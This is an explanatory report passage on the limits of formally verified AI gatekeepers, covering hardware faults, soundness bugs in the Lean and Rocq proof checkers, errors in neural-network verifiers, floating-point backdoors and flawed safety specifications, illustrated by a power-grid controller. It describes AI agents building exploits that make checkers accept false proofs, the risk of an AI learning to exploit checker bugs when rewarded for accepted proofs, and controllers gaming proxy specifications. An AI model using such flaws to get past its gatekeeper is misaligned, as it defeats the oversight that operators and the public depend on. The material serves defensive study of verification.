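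Even a simple processor can leak information. CHERIoT-Ibex has no branch predictor or cache, yet Ploix and colleagues report that another project, VeriCHERI, found a Meltdown-style weakness in it. A timing attack could in principle use it to reveal a little information about any word in memory. They add that their own kind of proof could not have found this weakness.

An information leak threatens a gatekeeper mainly when approval depends on a secret, because a leak does not change a proof checker's verdict. In Jin and colleagues' scheme, for example, anyone who extracted the processor's signing key could falsely certify that a guardrail had run.

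Specifications can omit permissions as well as timing. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) simulated the module that receives configuration commands in an open-source NVIDIA AI accelerator. They sent it 31 requests, and it forwarded 30 to internal units without checking whether the sender had permission. They tested the module in isolation, and the surrounding chip might block such requests. But if the specification only required the module to forward every valid request, a proof of correctness would not reveal the missing check.

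### Memory that changes without a write

Ordinary computer memory stores each bit as electric charge in a capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the memory refreshes every row of cells many times a second. A Rowhammer attack accesses one row so often that cells in neighbouring rows lose charge faster, and a cell that loses enough before its next refresh changes value. The attacking program never writes to that cell, so restricting where each program can write does not stop the attack.

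The proofs about Silver assume that memory returns what the processor last stored, so they do not cover such an attack.

For about a decade, published attacks mostly targeted the main memory of computers and phones. In 2025 researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated GPUHammer, an attack on the memory of an NVIDIA A6000 graphics card. They reduced an image classifier's accuracy from about 80% to less than 1% by flipping a single bit in its stored weights. NVIDIA advised customers to turn on error correction. Attacks published in 2026, including GDDRHammer, went further by corrupting the tables that control which parts of memory a GPU program can reach.

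The main danger to a gatekeeper is a bit flip in its own memory. An attacker normally has to run code on a machine that uses the same memory to cause one, so the operator can remove much of the risk by running the gatekeeper on its own computer with no other programs.

The table compares the main classes of hardware fault. "Design proof" here means a proof that the register-level design implements its instruction set.

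| Fault class | Example | What a design proof covers | Other protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic error | Pentium division bug | Excludes it in every circuit the proof includes | Testing; a second chip of a different design |
| Timing leak | Meltdown and Spectre | Nothing, unless the specification also restricts timing | A separate proof about timing; keeping untrusted programs off the machine |
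| Random fault | A particle flips a stored bit | Nothing | Error-correcting memory; a second machine |
| Manufacturing defect | A core that miscalculates when hot | Nothing | Tests before and during service; a second machine |
| Tampering | A back door added to the chip | Changes to the design before the proof, if they break the specification; nothing added later | Inspection and control of the supply chain |
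| Induced bit flips | Rowhammer | Nothing, because the proof assumes that memory keeps its contents | Error correction; extra refreshes; a dedicated machine |

Proofs can still help indirectly with physical faults. For example, engineers can prove that an error-correcting circuit repairs any single flipped bit in a word. But they have to measure whether flips occur one at a time, and an attacker may be able to cause several in the same word.

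### The VIPER dispute

People have disagreed over what "verified" means for a chip since VIPER, a 1980s microprocessor. A research establishment of Britain's Ministry of Defence designed it for safety-critical uses such as civil aviation and nuclear power plants, and commissioned proofs from the University of Cambridge. Sellers then marketed the chips as verified.

In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989), Cohn, who carried out the proofs, explained how little they established. Cohn had shown that a model dividing each instruction into steps agreed with the top-level specification. But both represented the arithmetic unit by the same expression, which the proof never evaluated. The proof would have succeeded whatever the unit calculated, so it could not have detected a bug like the Pentium's. A more detailed model did include arithmetic, but Cohn had not finished comparing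 it with the specification, and the model left out gates, transistors and electrical effects.

The connection to the actual chips was also weak. Manufacturers were already making them when the Cambridge work began, apparently from different design documents. Cohn found errors in the formal models that the chips did not have. Cohn had accidentally swapped two signal names in one description and derived plausible results from it before noticing.

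Cohn concluded from this that nobody can prove anything about any physical device or its designers' intentions, because logic applies only to descriptions. Verification relates a model of the device to a model of the intention, and no proof can establish that either model matches what it describes.

The philosopher James Fetzer made a related argument about software in *Program verification* (1988). People can prove things about algorithms because algorithms are logical structures. But a running program is a physical cause of events, so Fetzer concluded that proof could not guarantee its performance, even in theory. A group of computer scientists replied angrily in the letter *Editorial Process Verification* (1989). They said verification had never been meant to provide an absolute guarantee, and accused Fetzer of misrepresenting its purpose.

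Programmers ordinarily ignore hardware failures, covert channels and overheating. Paulson (2025) writes in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that someone has to deal with each of these, but not necessarily by formal proof. Error-correcting memory, for example, makes one of a proof's assumptions more likely to hold without proving it.

A simple model can be useful if its users know what it omits. Mike Gordon, who created the proof assistant that Cohn used, modelled circuits in logic. Paulson (2023) observes in *Mike Gordon and hardware verification* that these models have lasted well. More elaborate models that included signal strength seem not to have caught on. A logical model could describe the Pentium's faulty table, but it would not reveal a worn transistor.

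Cohn and Fetzer were right that a proof cannot establish how a physical device will behave, but this counts against careless claims more than against proofs. Cohn called verification vital and wanted people to understand its limits. In 1991 Charter Technologies, which had licensed VIPER, sued the Ministry of Defence, alleging that it had misrepresented what the proofs established. The company went into liquidation before a court could decide the case.

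## Errors in the verifier

Anyone who relies on a proof about a chip or a grid controller also relies on the program that checked the proof. That program should be sound, meaning it never accepts a false claim.

### Finding a proof and checking it

Finding the factors of 8,633 takes some trial and error, but anyone can confirm the answer, 89 × 97, with one multiplication. Proofs can also be easier to check than to find. An AI searches for a proof by any method and writes out every step, and a much simpler program confirms that each step is permitted by a fixed list of rules. As Tan (2026) points out in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, such a check does not depend on how the AI produced its output, but it is only as strong as the checker's soundness.

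Proof assistants such as Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean follow this plan. A core called the kernel checks proofs, and the tools that help users find them sit outside it. *Requirements on the use of Coq in the context of Common Criteria*, guidance from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, separates the kernel, which users have to trust, from the extensions, which they should use only in ways that cannot make the system inconsistent.

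A reviewer can read all 300 lines of a Metamath verifier and compare each rule with its mathematical definition. This is not practical for neural-network verifiers, because a reviewer would have to understand several large programs and could not see the code of some of them. α,β-CROWN, one of the best, runs on the machine-learning library PyTorch and NVIDIA's GPU software, and for some problems it also calls Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program. PyRAT, a rival, is closed source.

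### Bugs in proof assistants

Kernels in everyday use are much larger than a Metamath verifier, partly because their users want speed. Coq's developers keep a list of critical bugs, *critical-bugs.md*, which covers versions 8.0 to 8.20, or about 20 years. It has 56 entries: 49 fixed bugs, six unfixed ones and one that attackers probably could not have exploited. A few concern the standard library rather than the kernel.

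The largest group, 19 of the 49 fixed bugs, was in the code that decides whether two expressions are equal by evaluating them, including engines added to speed this up. One engine translated names into another programming language and could give True and False the same name. Another bug mixed up the cases of a data type when it had more than 256. An error in the check on certain infinite definitions survived for a long time, from before version 7.0 until the developers fixed it in 2014.

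Two more Rocq bugs became public in 2026. OSV's *CVE-2026-72714* describes a safety check that, if a user switched it off inside a module, stayed off after the module ended. Red Hat (2026) describes an error in the check that recursive definitions terminate. The error let a user define a number equal to its own successor. Either bug allows a proof of False, the statement that is never true. Every other statement follows from False, including any safety certificate.

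According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its entire release history. The developers extended the kernel for Lean 4, mainly for performance, and introduced some soundness bugs. Many more came to light in the summer of 2026. The August release notes from Lean (2026) list five soundness bugs and a possible sixth, and Lean's September notes describe three further ways to prove False.

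In the best-known case, on 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a joke proof, produced with AI assistance, that appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted the proof because the kernel did not check some parameters of nested data types. The proof could therefore read a field from one kind of record as if it belonged to another. In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) used the same flaw to prove that 0 = 1 with Lean's strictest checking turned on.

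Kumar's file also passed nanoda, an independently written checker for Lean proofs. Nanoda did not have the kernel's bug, according to Lean, but the same file exploited an unrelated bug in nanoda.

Other failures came from code underneath the kernel, where a review of the kernel alone would not have found them. Lean counts the references to each piece of memory to determine when it can be freed. According to Lean's notes for an August patch, a crafted input could push this 32-bit counter past its maximum on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. The kernel would then keep using memory that it had already freed, which an attacker could exploit to produce a proof of False. Old versions of GMP, the library that Lean uses for very large numbers, could also produce unsound results.

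Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrated another bug, in a function that cuts pieces out of text, with a nonsensical proof that Lean displayed as correct. The security company found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code, and stresses that the kernel itself was sound in this case.

Few people would run into these bugs by accident. According to Lean's September notes, all three bugs they describe require a deliberately constructed input, so they matter mainly for proofs from an untrusted source, which are the proofs a gatekeeper checks. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found those three bugs with the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent then built two different exploits for one of them. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, commented on the Collatz case that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels." Even an AI that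 isn't malicious could learn to do this if its training rewards every proof the checker accepts, including those that exploit a bug.

### Solvers and neural-network verifiers

Engineers often use an automatic solver, such as an SMT solver, where writing a full proof would be too slow. An SMT solver extends a SAT solver to formulas about numbers, arrays and other data. The engineer uses it to search for a situation in which the controller breaks its specification. A result of "unsatisfiable" means that no such situation exists and the controller is safe, so a wrong "unsatisfiable" amounts to a false proof.

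Researchers look for such errors by fuzzing, which means feeding a solver large numbers of automatically generated formulas. In 2020 a fuzzer called STORM, run on seven mature solvers, found 29 previously unknown bugs of this dangerous kind.

A guarantee about a learned controller needs a verifier for neural networks. A typical task is to prove that a network's output stays positive for every input in some region. Most leading tools calculate a range for each neuron's output. If a neuron computes 2x − y, and x and y each lie between 0 and 1, its output lies between −1 and 2. The tool uses that range to calculate ranges for the next layer, and so on to the network's output. If the final range is too wide to show whether the output stays positive, the tool splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again.

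It is hard to tell when a verifier is wrong, because often nobody knows the right answer. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) solved this in *SoundnessBench* by training networks with known faults. They trained each network to misclassify chosen inputs and to resist the usual attacks that search for mistakes. The 26 small networks had 206 hidden counterexamples, so any verifier that declared one of these cases safe had to be wrong.

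Zhou and colleagues tested four verifiers, one of them in two versions:

| Verifier | False claims of safety | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 7 or 10, depending on settings | An error in a shared library |
| NeuralSAT | 4 or 10, depending on settings | The same library error |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | Unknown, possibly its use of Gurobi |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | – |
| PyRAT | 0 | – |

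PyRAT and the newer Marabou could not process two of the networks, on which the older Marabou made 19 of its 29 errors.

Two verifiers agreed on a false answer because both used a library that miscalculated average pooling. An average pooling layer slides a small window over an image and averages the values inside it. The library's code was written for windows that move by their own width at each step, and it gave wrong bounds without a warning when a window moved by any other distance. The library's developers have since fixed the error.

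At its worst setting, α,β-CROWN accepted about 5% of the false claims. Under the unfavourable estimate for defective chips, a proof checker would accept a given bad proof one time in 10,000. These figures are not directly comparable, since Zhou and colleagues chose hard cases and one bug caused all ten errors. But an AI that finds a software bug can get the same kind of false claim accepted every time, whereas it would have to wait for a defective chip to err.

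*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition's main track returned at least one incorrect result. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems and returned one incorrect result. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, solved 2,637 and returned 94 incorrect results, or about one in every 29 answers. Agate, an early prototype, returned 955 incorrect results. Vibecheck, which its developers describe as "vibe-coded", or written largely by AI, came second and returned no incorrect results.

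These counts combine false proofs of safety with claimed violations for which the tool gave no valid counterexample. They can also miss false proofs, because when tools disagree, the organisers reject a claim of safety only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. For this reason, the previous year's contest, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), included a version of SoundnessBench.

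### When the proof and the chip use different arithmetic

A verifier without bugs can still give a guarantee that fails in use. Most neural-network verifiers prove statements about real numbers, which have unlimited precision, but chips round nearly every result. Suppose the last neuron of a grid controller adds 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216, and the controller keeps a power line connected only if the total is positive. The exact total is 1, so the verifier proves that the line stays connected. A chip that adds the numbers in that order in 32-bit floating point rounds the first sum to 16,777,216, gets a total of 0 and disconnects the line.

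| Arithmetic | Order of addition | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Real numbers | Any | 1 |
| 32-bit floating point | Left to right | 0 |
| 32-bit floating point | The two large numbers first | 1 |
| 64-bit floating point | Left to right | 1 |

16,777,216 is 2²⁴. A 32-bit floating-point number holds only 24 significant binary digits, so it cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1, and the chip rounds the sum back to 2²⁴. Subtracting 2²⁴ then leaves 0 instead of 1, so the chip disconnects a line that the verifier proved would stay connected.

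The chip rounds correctly here, as the standard for floating-point arithmetic requires. A proof that the chip implements the standard would show that the answer has to be 0. The verifier modelled different arithmetic, so a verified chip alone would not repair the guarantee.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used an efficient search to find inputs that violated a verifier's claims about an ordinary trained network. They also built networks that made another verifier give wrong results. A year later, Zombori and colleagues hid a backdoor in a network by exploiting rounding errors in the verifier's optimisation software. Verifiers that only propagate ranges of values through the network do not have that weakness.

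In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed that those verifiers have a different error. They took a network that recognises handwritten digits and added neurons like the one above as detectors. A detector's output reveals the precision of the chip's arithmetic or the order in which the chip adds numbers. In the chosen conditions, the detector makes the network give wrong answers, cutting its accuracy from 98.11% to 0.11%.

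Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten set-ups. Every set-up missed the backdoor that depended on precision. Three other backdoors depended on the order of addition. All ten set-ups caught the easiest of these, four caught the next, and none caught the hardest. The researchers consider the four successes lucky, because those verifiers' methods don't guarantee that they cover every order.

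The order of additions is hard to control because software splits a long sum among many processing units, and the split can depend on settings that seem irrelevant. On a GPU running PyTorch, the easiest backdoor was active when the network processed one image at a time but not when it processed ten. An operator could therefore invalidate a proof by changing how many inputs the controller processes at once. The hardest backdoor did not activate in any of the eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried, though they argue that a sound verifier should still have found it.

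An ordinary network is unlikely to contain weights of 16 million that cancel out, so rounding usually changes its outputs only slightly, and a verifier can allow for this error. When a chip adds n numbers in any order, the rounding error is at most about (n − 1) × u × S, where u is the largest relative error of one addition (2⁻²⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic) and S is the sum of the numbers' absolute values. For 512 numbers between −1 and 1, the error is at most about 0.016, so if the verifier proves that the exact total exceeds 0.02, the chip's total will also be positive.

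For the three numbers in the grid example, the formula allows an error of 4, so the verifier cannot prove that a total of 1 stays positive and correctly refuses to certify the controller. But errors carry over from layer to layer, and in a deep network the allowance can grow too large for the verifier to prove anything useful.

Szász and colleagues expect that a practical solution will need strong assumptions about the machine that runs the network. If the order of addition, the precision and the rounding are fixed and known, a verifier can follow the same steps and cover the chip's actual output. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as integers with a fixed scale, so sums are the same in any order as long as the total fits in the available bits. Both options can be slower than normal GPU arithmetic, but they would probably be fast enough for a controller with five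 minutes per decision.

Verified hardware helps with this approach because it gives the verifier an exact description of each arithmetic operation. Proof assistants are also getting better at using such descriptions. Until August 2026, users of Lean could prove almost nothing about Lean's floating-point numbers. That month's release gave the numbers a logical definition, which the developers compared with real machine arithmetic on a standard set of test cases. Users can now prove, for example, that 0.1 + 0.2 does not equal 0.3 in this arithmetic.

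### Certificates and additional checkers

A solver needs less trust if it writes out its reasoning. Many SAT solvers can attach a certificate to an "unsatisfiable" answer, and Tan notes that some of the programs that check these certificates have been formally verified. A bug in the solver then leads to a certificate that fails the check.

Certificates for neural networks are less developed. Zhou and colleagues note that some tools produce them, but that each method works only with a particular verifier. Ladner and colleagues call requiring such proofs a longer-term goal for the competition. A certificate would have exposed the average-pooling error only if the checker had worked out the layer's behaviour from the network file without using the faulty library. A certificate that assumes real-number arithmetic also doesn't cover rounding errors.

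A gatekeeper can also run several checkers and act only if all of them accept. This has helped in practice. VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions Omits Unsafe Universe Checking* describes an unfixed Rocq bug that hides an unsafe step from the built-in audit, but the separate checker coqchk rejects the resulting file. The separate Lean checker nanoda rejected both of the OpenAI agent's exploits.

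But nanoda accepted a false proof based on another bug Selsam reported, because it shared the official kernel's flaw. The Collatz file passed both checkers without relying on a shared flaw. An attacker can write one proof that exploits a different bug in each checker, so the calculation for independent chip failures does not apply. A second checker still makes the attack harder, because the attacker has to find two bugs that one file can exploit.

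The most ambitious remedy is to prove the checker correct. *Lean4Lean* is a project to do this for a Lean checker written in Lean. It builds on a 2019 proof by Mario Carneiro that Lean's logic is consistent if a strong version of set theory is. That proof covers Lean's rules, but the bugs of 2026 were in the code that applied them. A proof about the checker's code would rule out many such bugs, though the memory bug shows that errors can also come from the software beneath the checker. The proof checker compiled for the slow Silver processor avoids this gap because its proof extends down to the processor's design.

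Giving the checker fewer features may be easier. In 2024, *Lean4Lean* named three additions to the Lean 4 kernel: arithmetic on very large numbers, nested data types, and a faster way to read fields from records. The soundness problems of 2026 involved all three. A gatekeeper's checker could leave them out, but proofs would be longer and checks slower. That would be a poor tradeoff for mathematicians, who check huge libraries of proofs every day, but a reasonable one for a grid operator who needs one answer every five minutes.

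## Specifications that miss what was meant

A proof checker with no bugs will still accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. The grid operator therefore also needs the safety specification to be adequate, so that meeting it amounts to being safe in the sense people meant. Adequacy is separate from whether the world model predicts the grid correctly. Cohn's point about VIPER, that no proof can show that a formula matches what people intended, applies here too.

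### Three ways to miss

Suppose the grid's specification requires the frequency f to stay within half a hertz of 50 throughout the next hour:

for all t: |f(t) − 50| ≤ 0.5

The formula doesn't require customers to receive electricity, so a controller could satisfy it by cutting off a city whenever demand exceeds supply. The gatekeeper would approve the action because the proof would be valid.

Engineers can also include the right property but state it wrongly. Suppose they decide to allow a brief dip after a power station fails at time t, provided the frequency is back in the band within 60 seconds and stays there. They should write:

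for all s ≥ t + 60: |f(s) − 50| ≤ 0.5

Instead they write:

for some s from t to t + 60: |f(s) − 50| ≤ 0.5

When the failure occurs, the frequency is normally still in the band. Choosing s = t then satisfies the second formula whatever happens afterwards, so every controller passes.

A specification can also use a proxy that comes apart from its purpose. Harm from power cuts is hard to measure, so the engineers might limit the number of disconnected customers, D:

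for all t: D(t) ≤ 1,000

Counting every customer equally works reasonably well while outages strike at random, since most customers are households. But a capable controller trying to balance the grid by disconnecting as few customers as possible would cut off those who use the most power, such as a hospital, which counts as one customer, just like a flat. The engineers wrote the formula they intended, but it fails only when a controller optimises against it.

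Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this problem as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. They conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate for an AI that is good at planning. They also want every specification to be fully satisfiable, so that the AI gains nothing by optimising further. The limit on disconnections can be fully satisfied and still fails, because the controller keeps minimising cost within the limit.

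### From collision avoidance to "no harm"

Engineers routinely write safety specifications for controllers. For example, a robot might have to stay at least half a metre from every person, which can be written as a single inequality. Dalrymple and colleagues contrast such cases with a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world. Engineers could instead forbid advice that the AI "believes" to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

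Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of producing a specification by how much safety each would provide if it worked, from level 0 to level 7. Level 0 has no specification, level 1 relies on human judges, and level 2 has an AI interpret instructions written in ordinary language. The table shows what the higher levels might look like for the power grid.

| Level | How people produce the specification | Possible example for the grid |
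|---|---|---|
| 3 | They write limited properties by hand | The frequency stays in its band |
| 4 | They write the logic, and neural networks supply some of the concepts | No power cut at any building that a trained network classifies as a hospital |
| 5 | AI drafts the parts, and people audit all of them | AI-drafted definitions of "hospital" and "essential supply", each checked by engineers |
| 6 | They write comprehensive properties by hand | A full definition of harm from power cuts |
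| 7 | They encode everything humans might want, in every context | No known example |

Collision avoidance fits level 3. A general rule against harm needs either learned concepts, which may be wrong in unusual cases, or a comprehensive definition that nobody has written.

One proposed response to this difficulty is to use conservative specifications, which forbid more than necessary. The grid operator could bar the controller from disconnecting anyone. That protects the hospital, but the gatekeeper would also stop the controller from cutting off a few factories to prevent a national blackout.

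Another suggestion is to specify the whole system instead of its parts. Nobody can write a formula for which camera images contain a pedestrian, but engineers can require that a car not hit pedestrians. This helps when the concept that is hard to define belongs to a component, but less with "no harm", where the desired outcome is itself hard to define.

Engineers could try to learn the specification from human choices, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that even unlimited data may fit several goals. They expect AI to help by proposing specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two candidates differ. For the near term, they recommend tasks with simpler specifications, such as building a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

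Finally, they point out that most approaches to AI safety, not just guaranteed-safe AI, need a formal statement of what the AI should do. That is a fair answer to a rival research programme, but an operator who promises a one-in-a-million risk of harm depends more on the specification than one who makes no such promise.

### How often formal statements miss the request

In *FCP*, Shashank (2026) divides the claim that a system meets a requirement into two parts. Conformance means that the system satisfies a formal reading of the requirement, and software can often decide whether it does. Fidelity means that the formal reading matches what the requirement meant. No procedure can decide fidelity, but one counterexample can refute it.

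A workflow gives false assurance when it certifies a requirement that the system violates under the intended reading. Let M be the system, A the assumptions and φ the property, and let A* and φ* be what the author of the requirement intended. False assurance then typically looks like this:

M satisfies "if A, then φ", but M does not satisfy "if A*, then φ*"

Shashank had Claude models translate the written requirements for four small hardware designs into formal properties. All 98 translations were well formed, but only 44 (45%) were equivalent to a carefully checked reference version. A workflow that relied on the translations certified 56 of 244 violated requirements (23%) as met. In one case, a model turned the rule that nobody may add data to a full queue into an assumption, so the proofs did not cover what the queue would do if someone broke the rule.

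Shashank's own method, the Formal Context Protocol, certified none of the 244 violations. Among other checks, it requires two independently written readings to agree. On the correct designs, it accepted only 31 of 104 readings without human review. Shashank deliberately put faults and contradictions into the test material, so the 23% is not a base rate for industrial hardware.

The same study included ten programming tasks, each with a planted contradiction. One task required both free shipping on orders of $50 or more and that adding items never lower the total charge. With shipping, a $49.99 order costs $54.98, while a $50.00 order costs $50.00, so no program can follow both rules. Three models detected the conflict and resolved it in three different ways. Each model's program then passed all the tests that model had written, 745 in one case. Across the ten tasks, the models' own tests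 would have certified all 33 violations, while the protocol certified three.

Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that specifications are hard to check because only the user knows what was meant. Removing duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one 2 or deleting both. Experts also overlook omissions. In one case, reviewers gave a strong rating to a specification for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists but did not require the result to contain every shared element, so a program that always returned an empty list would have passed.

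In *DafnyCert*, Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) searched for such gaps on a larger scale. They call a specification weak if it allows more than one output for some valid input, and they prove it is weak by finding a second program that meets it but gives a different output. Of 3,910 verified programs in two public collections, 3,323 (85%) had weak specifications. One program calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder, but its specification requires only that the output not be negative, so a program that always returns zero also meets it.

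A good safety specification is often weak in this sense, because a grid operator usually has many safe options, so the 85% does not measure how many specifications are unsafe. The mistakes in the labels are more worrying. In the hand-labelled collection, 20 of 218 labels were wrong, and in 19 of those the reviewers had called a weak specification strong.

Mathematicians have the same problem when they translate statements into formal languages, and the error rate depends partly on how carefully they check. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) reports errors in about 40% of the formal statements in a widely used set of competition problems. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 statements in which a human expert reviews every contribution. Its contributors have fixed 291 mistranslations, about one for every 26 statements, and more may remain. In verified software, an audit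 described in *Vero* (2026) found 38 defective specifications in nine of 43 projects. Seven of the specifications lacked necessary conditions on the inputs.

An AI that writes a specification for a faulty program may copy the bug into the specification. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models 903 faulty programs and their original requirements, without mentioning the faults. Only about a quarter of the programs received a specification that clearly matched the requirement. In nearly half of the other cases, the specification was not syntactically valid, so the verifier could not use it. In most of the rest, the program failed verification. But 4% to 9% of the faulty programs passed, depending on the model. When one passed, the specification more often described the faulty behaviour than merely failed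 to exclude it. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the three models, had the lowest rate of false passes, although it produced hardly more faithful specifications than the others.

*Re:Form* (2025) analysed 115 failures by a small model trained with reinforcement learning to write verified programs. Weak specifications also accounted for 60 of these failures, and many of those programs passed verification.

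Some low test scores reveal little about whether specifications capture what was meant. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested specifications that AI models had written for 164 programming problems. Only 28% of the best model's specifications passed. But many failed because of syntax errors, and the AI prover used in the test could confirm only 30% of the specifications that human experts had written.

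### Using AI to check specifications

A language model can compare a specification with the original request. Amster, Baker and colleagues tested this in *claimcheck* (2026) on 3,234 pairs of requests and formal statements in four languages. A model that saw both texts scored 80–84%, averaging its accuracy on matching and mismatched pairs. Scores rose to 88–93% when one model translated the formal statement back into English without seeing the request and a second model compared the translation with the request. The researchers suggest that a model that already knows the request is about sorting tends to assume that the specification describes sorting.

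Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms, whereas a gatekeeper's operator would worry more about missed errors. On statements in Lean, the two-step method missed about 12% of the mismatches, while a single model given the same hints about what to look for missed only 4%. Many of the mismatches were mechanical changes, such as negating a statement, so these figures may not apply to subtle omissions.

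Another approach is to have two models formalise the same request separately. If their versions differ in meaning, at least one must be wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because both models can misread the request in the same way. In Shashank's hardware study, the two models agreed 11 times and were wrong in two of those cases, because both had misread the same ambiguous sentence.

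Proof search can also expose a bad specification. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and disprove the statements in *Formal Conjectures*, and the people who inspect its results mostly find misstated problems. Experts are suspicious of an easy proof of a famous conjecture, but nobody would be surprised by a proof that a grid action is safe, so an AI could find a similar flaw in the gatekeeper's specification without anyone investigating. The operator would have to search for such flaws deliberately, for example by asking an AI for the most damaging action that still meets the specification.

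People may find it easier to judge such examples than formulas. Lahiri describes a tool that shows users specific inputs on which candidate programs disagree and asks which result they want. In a study of 15 professional developers, the tool raised the share of correct judgements about AI-written code from 40% to 84%. Grid engineers could answer similar questions, such as whether the controller should cut off a hospital or let the frequency fall to 49.4 hertz, but only if a person or a tool raised them.

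### Systems without a specification

Mike Dodds doubts that most systems have a precise specification that someone could simply write down. In Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025), he imagines aliens who will spare humanity only if it delivers a verified version of GCC, a widely used compiler. This would be extremely expensive, but researchers have already verified a smaller compiler and know how to proceed. If the aliens demanded a verified web browser instead, nobody could formally define what a browser is.

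Dodds hypothesizes that verification is "not difficult, merely expensive" once a good specification exists. Useful specifications tend to be mathematically clean, easy to reason about and widely agreed on. They also describe a system with a clear boundary and change little when the system does. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels have such specifications, but Dodds considers them a tiny and unrepresentative niche. Most other systems have many informal specifications, including manuals, slide decks and users' expectations.

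However, a safety guarantee does not require a specification of the entire system. Dodds mentions the programming language Rust, whose compiler can guarantee that a program has no memory errors without a specification of what the program is for. Similarly, engineers can specify a frequency band for a grid without formally describing everything the grid should do. Dodds's argument is therefore much stronger against a guarantee of "no harm" than against a narrow gatekeeper.

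AI is making proofs easier to produce, but that does not supply the missing specifications. Ammann expects that as proof search scales up, what people have to trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". ARIA's programme therefore includes tools to help people express requirements they have never written down, and to show auditors edge cases and counterexamples. It also covers who should decide which risks are acceptable. The grid's limit of one in a million is such a decision. Engineers can estimate what a stricter limit would cost, but that does not settle how much risk the grid's customers should bear.

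### Instruction sets and safety compared

A processor's instruction set has most of the qualities Dodds looks for. The table compares the instruction set, the grid's frequency band and a general rule against harm on these qualities.

| Quality | Instruction set | Frequency band | "No harm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematically clean | Yes, for the results of most instructions | Yes | No accepted definition |
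| Easy to reason about | Yes, one instruction at a time | Yes, given a model of the grid | Requires judgements about causes and alternatives |
| Clear boundary | Registers and memory | Frequency at named points | Effects can spread anywhere |
| Broad agreement | Chip designers and compiler writers share it | Grid operators share it | People disagree about many cases |
| Stable | New versions mostly add instructions | Changes rarely | Changes with circumstances and values |

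People can also test their understanding of an instruction set, whereas no comparable set of tests exists for "safe". Kan and Ertel discovered their misreadings of RISC-V by running its official test programs. Compilers and operating systems depend on the RISC-V specification every day, so a disagreement between it and a chip has many chances to show up.

Even so, instruction sets omit properties that matter, such as the timing that Meltdown and Spectre exploited. A formal model of an instruction set can also omit something the chip's manual specifies. Silva and colleagues cite the verified compiler CompCert, whose model of the PowerPC instruction set left out the manual's limit on the width of a field that holds a constant. The model allowed constants too large for the real instruction.

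Instruction sets have this advantage, but hardware in general does not. Shashank wrote the hardware requirements in the style of industrial documents, and the AI models translated fewer than half of them correctly. The documents also contained mistakes that Shashank had not planted. One required a component to respond within 12 clock cycles, although no design could guarantee fewer than 17. Even the reference version left out a requirement. A gatekeeper's processor can use a shared, well-tested instruction set, but its network card or an AI accelerator may be specified only by a document like these.

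Omissions are also easier to repair in the specification of an instruction set than in that of a power grid. Once researchers knew about timing leaks, they could write specifications that restricted timing. If the grid operator discovers the hospital loophole, the engineers can add hospitals to the specification, but the new version may still let the controller cut off someone who depends on a ventilator at home.

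## World models that differ from the world

Suppose the engineers fix the specification so that it protects hospitals and people on ventilators at home. A valid proof then shows that an action is safe for the grid their equations describe, but the actual grid may behave differently. World-model fidelity is how closely the model matches the real world, or how reliably it errs on the side of caution.

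Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, treat fidelity and adequacy as separate assumptions. In their scheme, an AI agent must supply a proof with every tool call. Fidelity requires the recorded state to remain true of the world while each operation runs. This is easier when the record describes a past event than when it describes a current condition. "The hotel confirmed the booking at noon" remains true after a cancellation, but "the booking is confirmed" does not. For a grid operator, "the meter read 50.02 hertz at noon" is a more reliable assumption than "the frequency is 50.02 hertz", though it supports fewer conclusions about what is safe now.

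### Levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models, as they do specifications, by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Possible example for the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the training data contain hidden assumptions about the world | A controller trained on past grid data |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts the frequency |
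| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test against human-made ones | An AI that proposes grid equations and gives enough weight to the textbook ones |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | AI-drafted equations that grid engineers have checked line by line |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | Generator equations with a proof that they cover everything the laws of physics allow |
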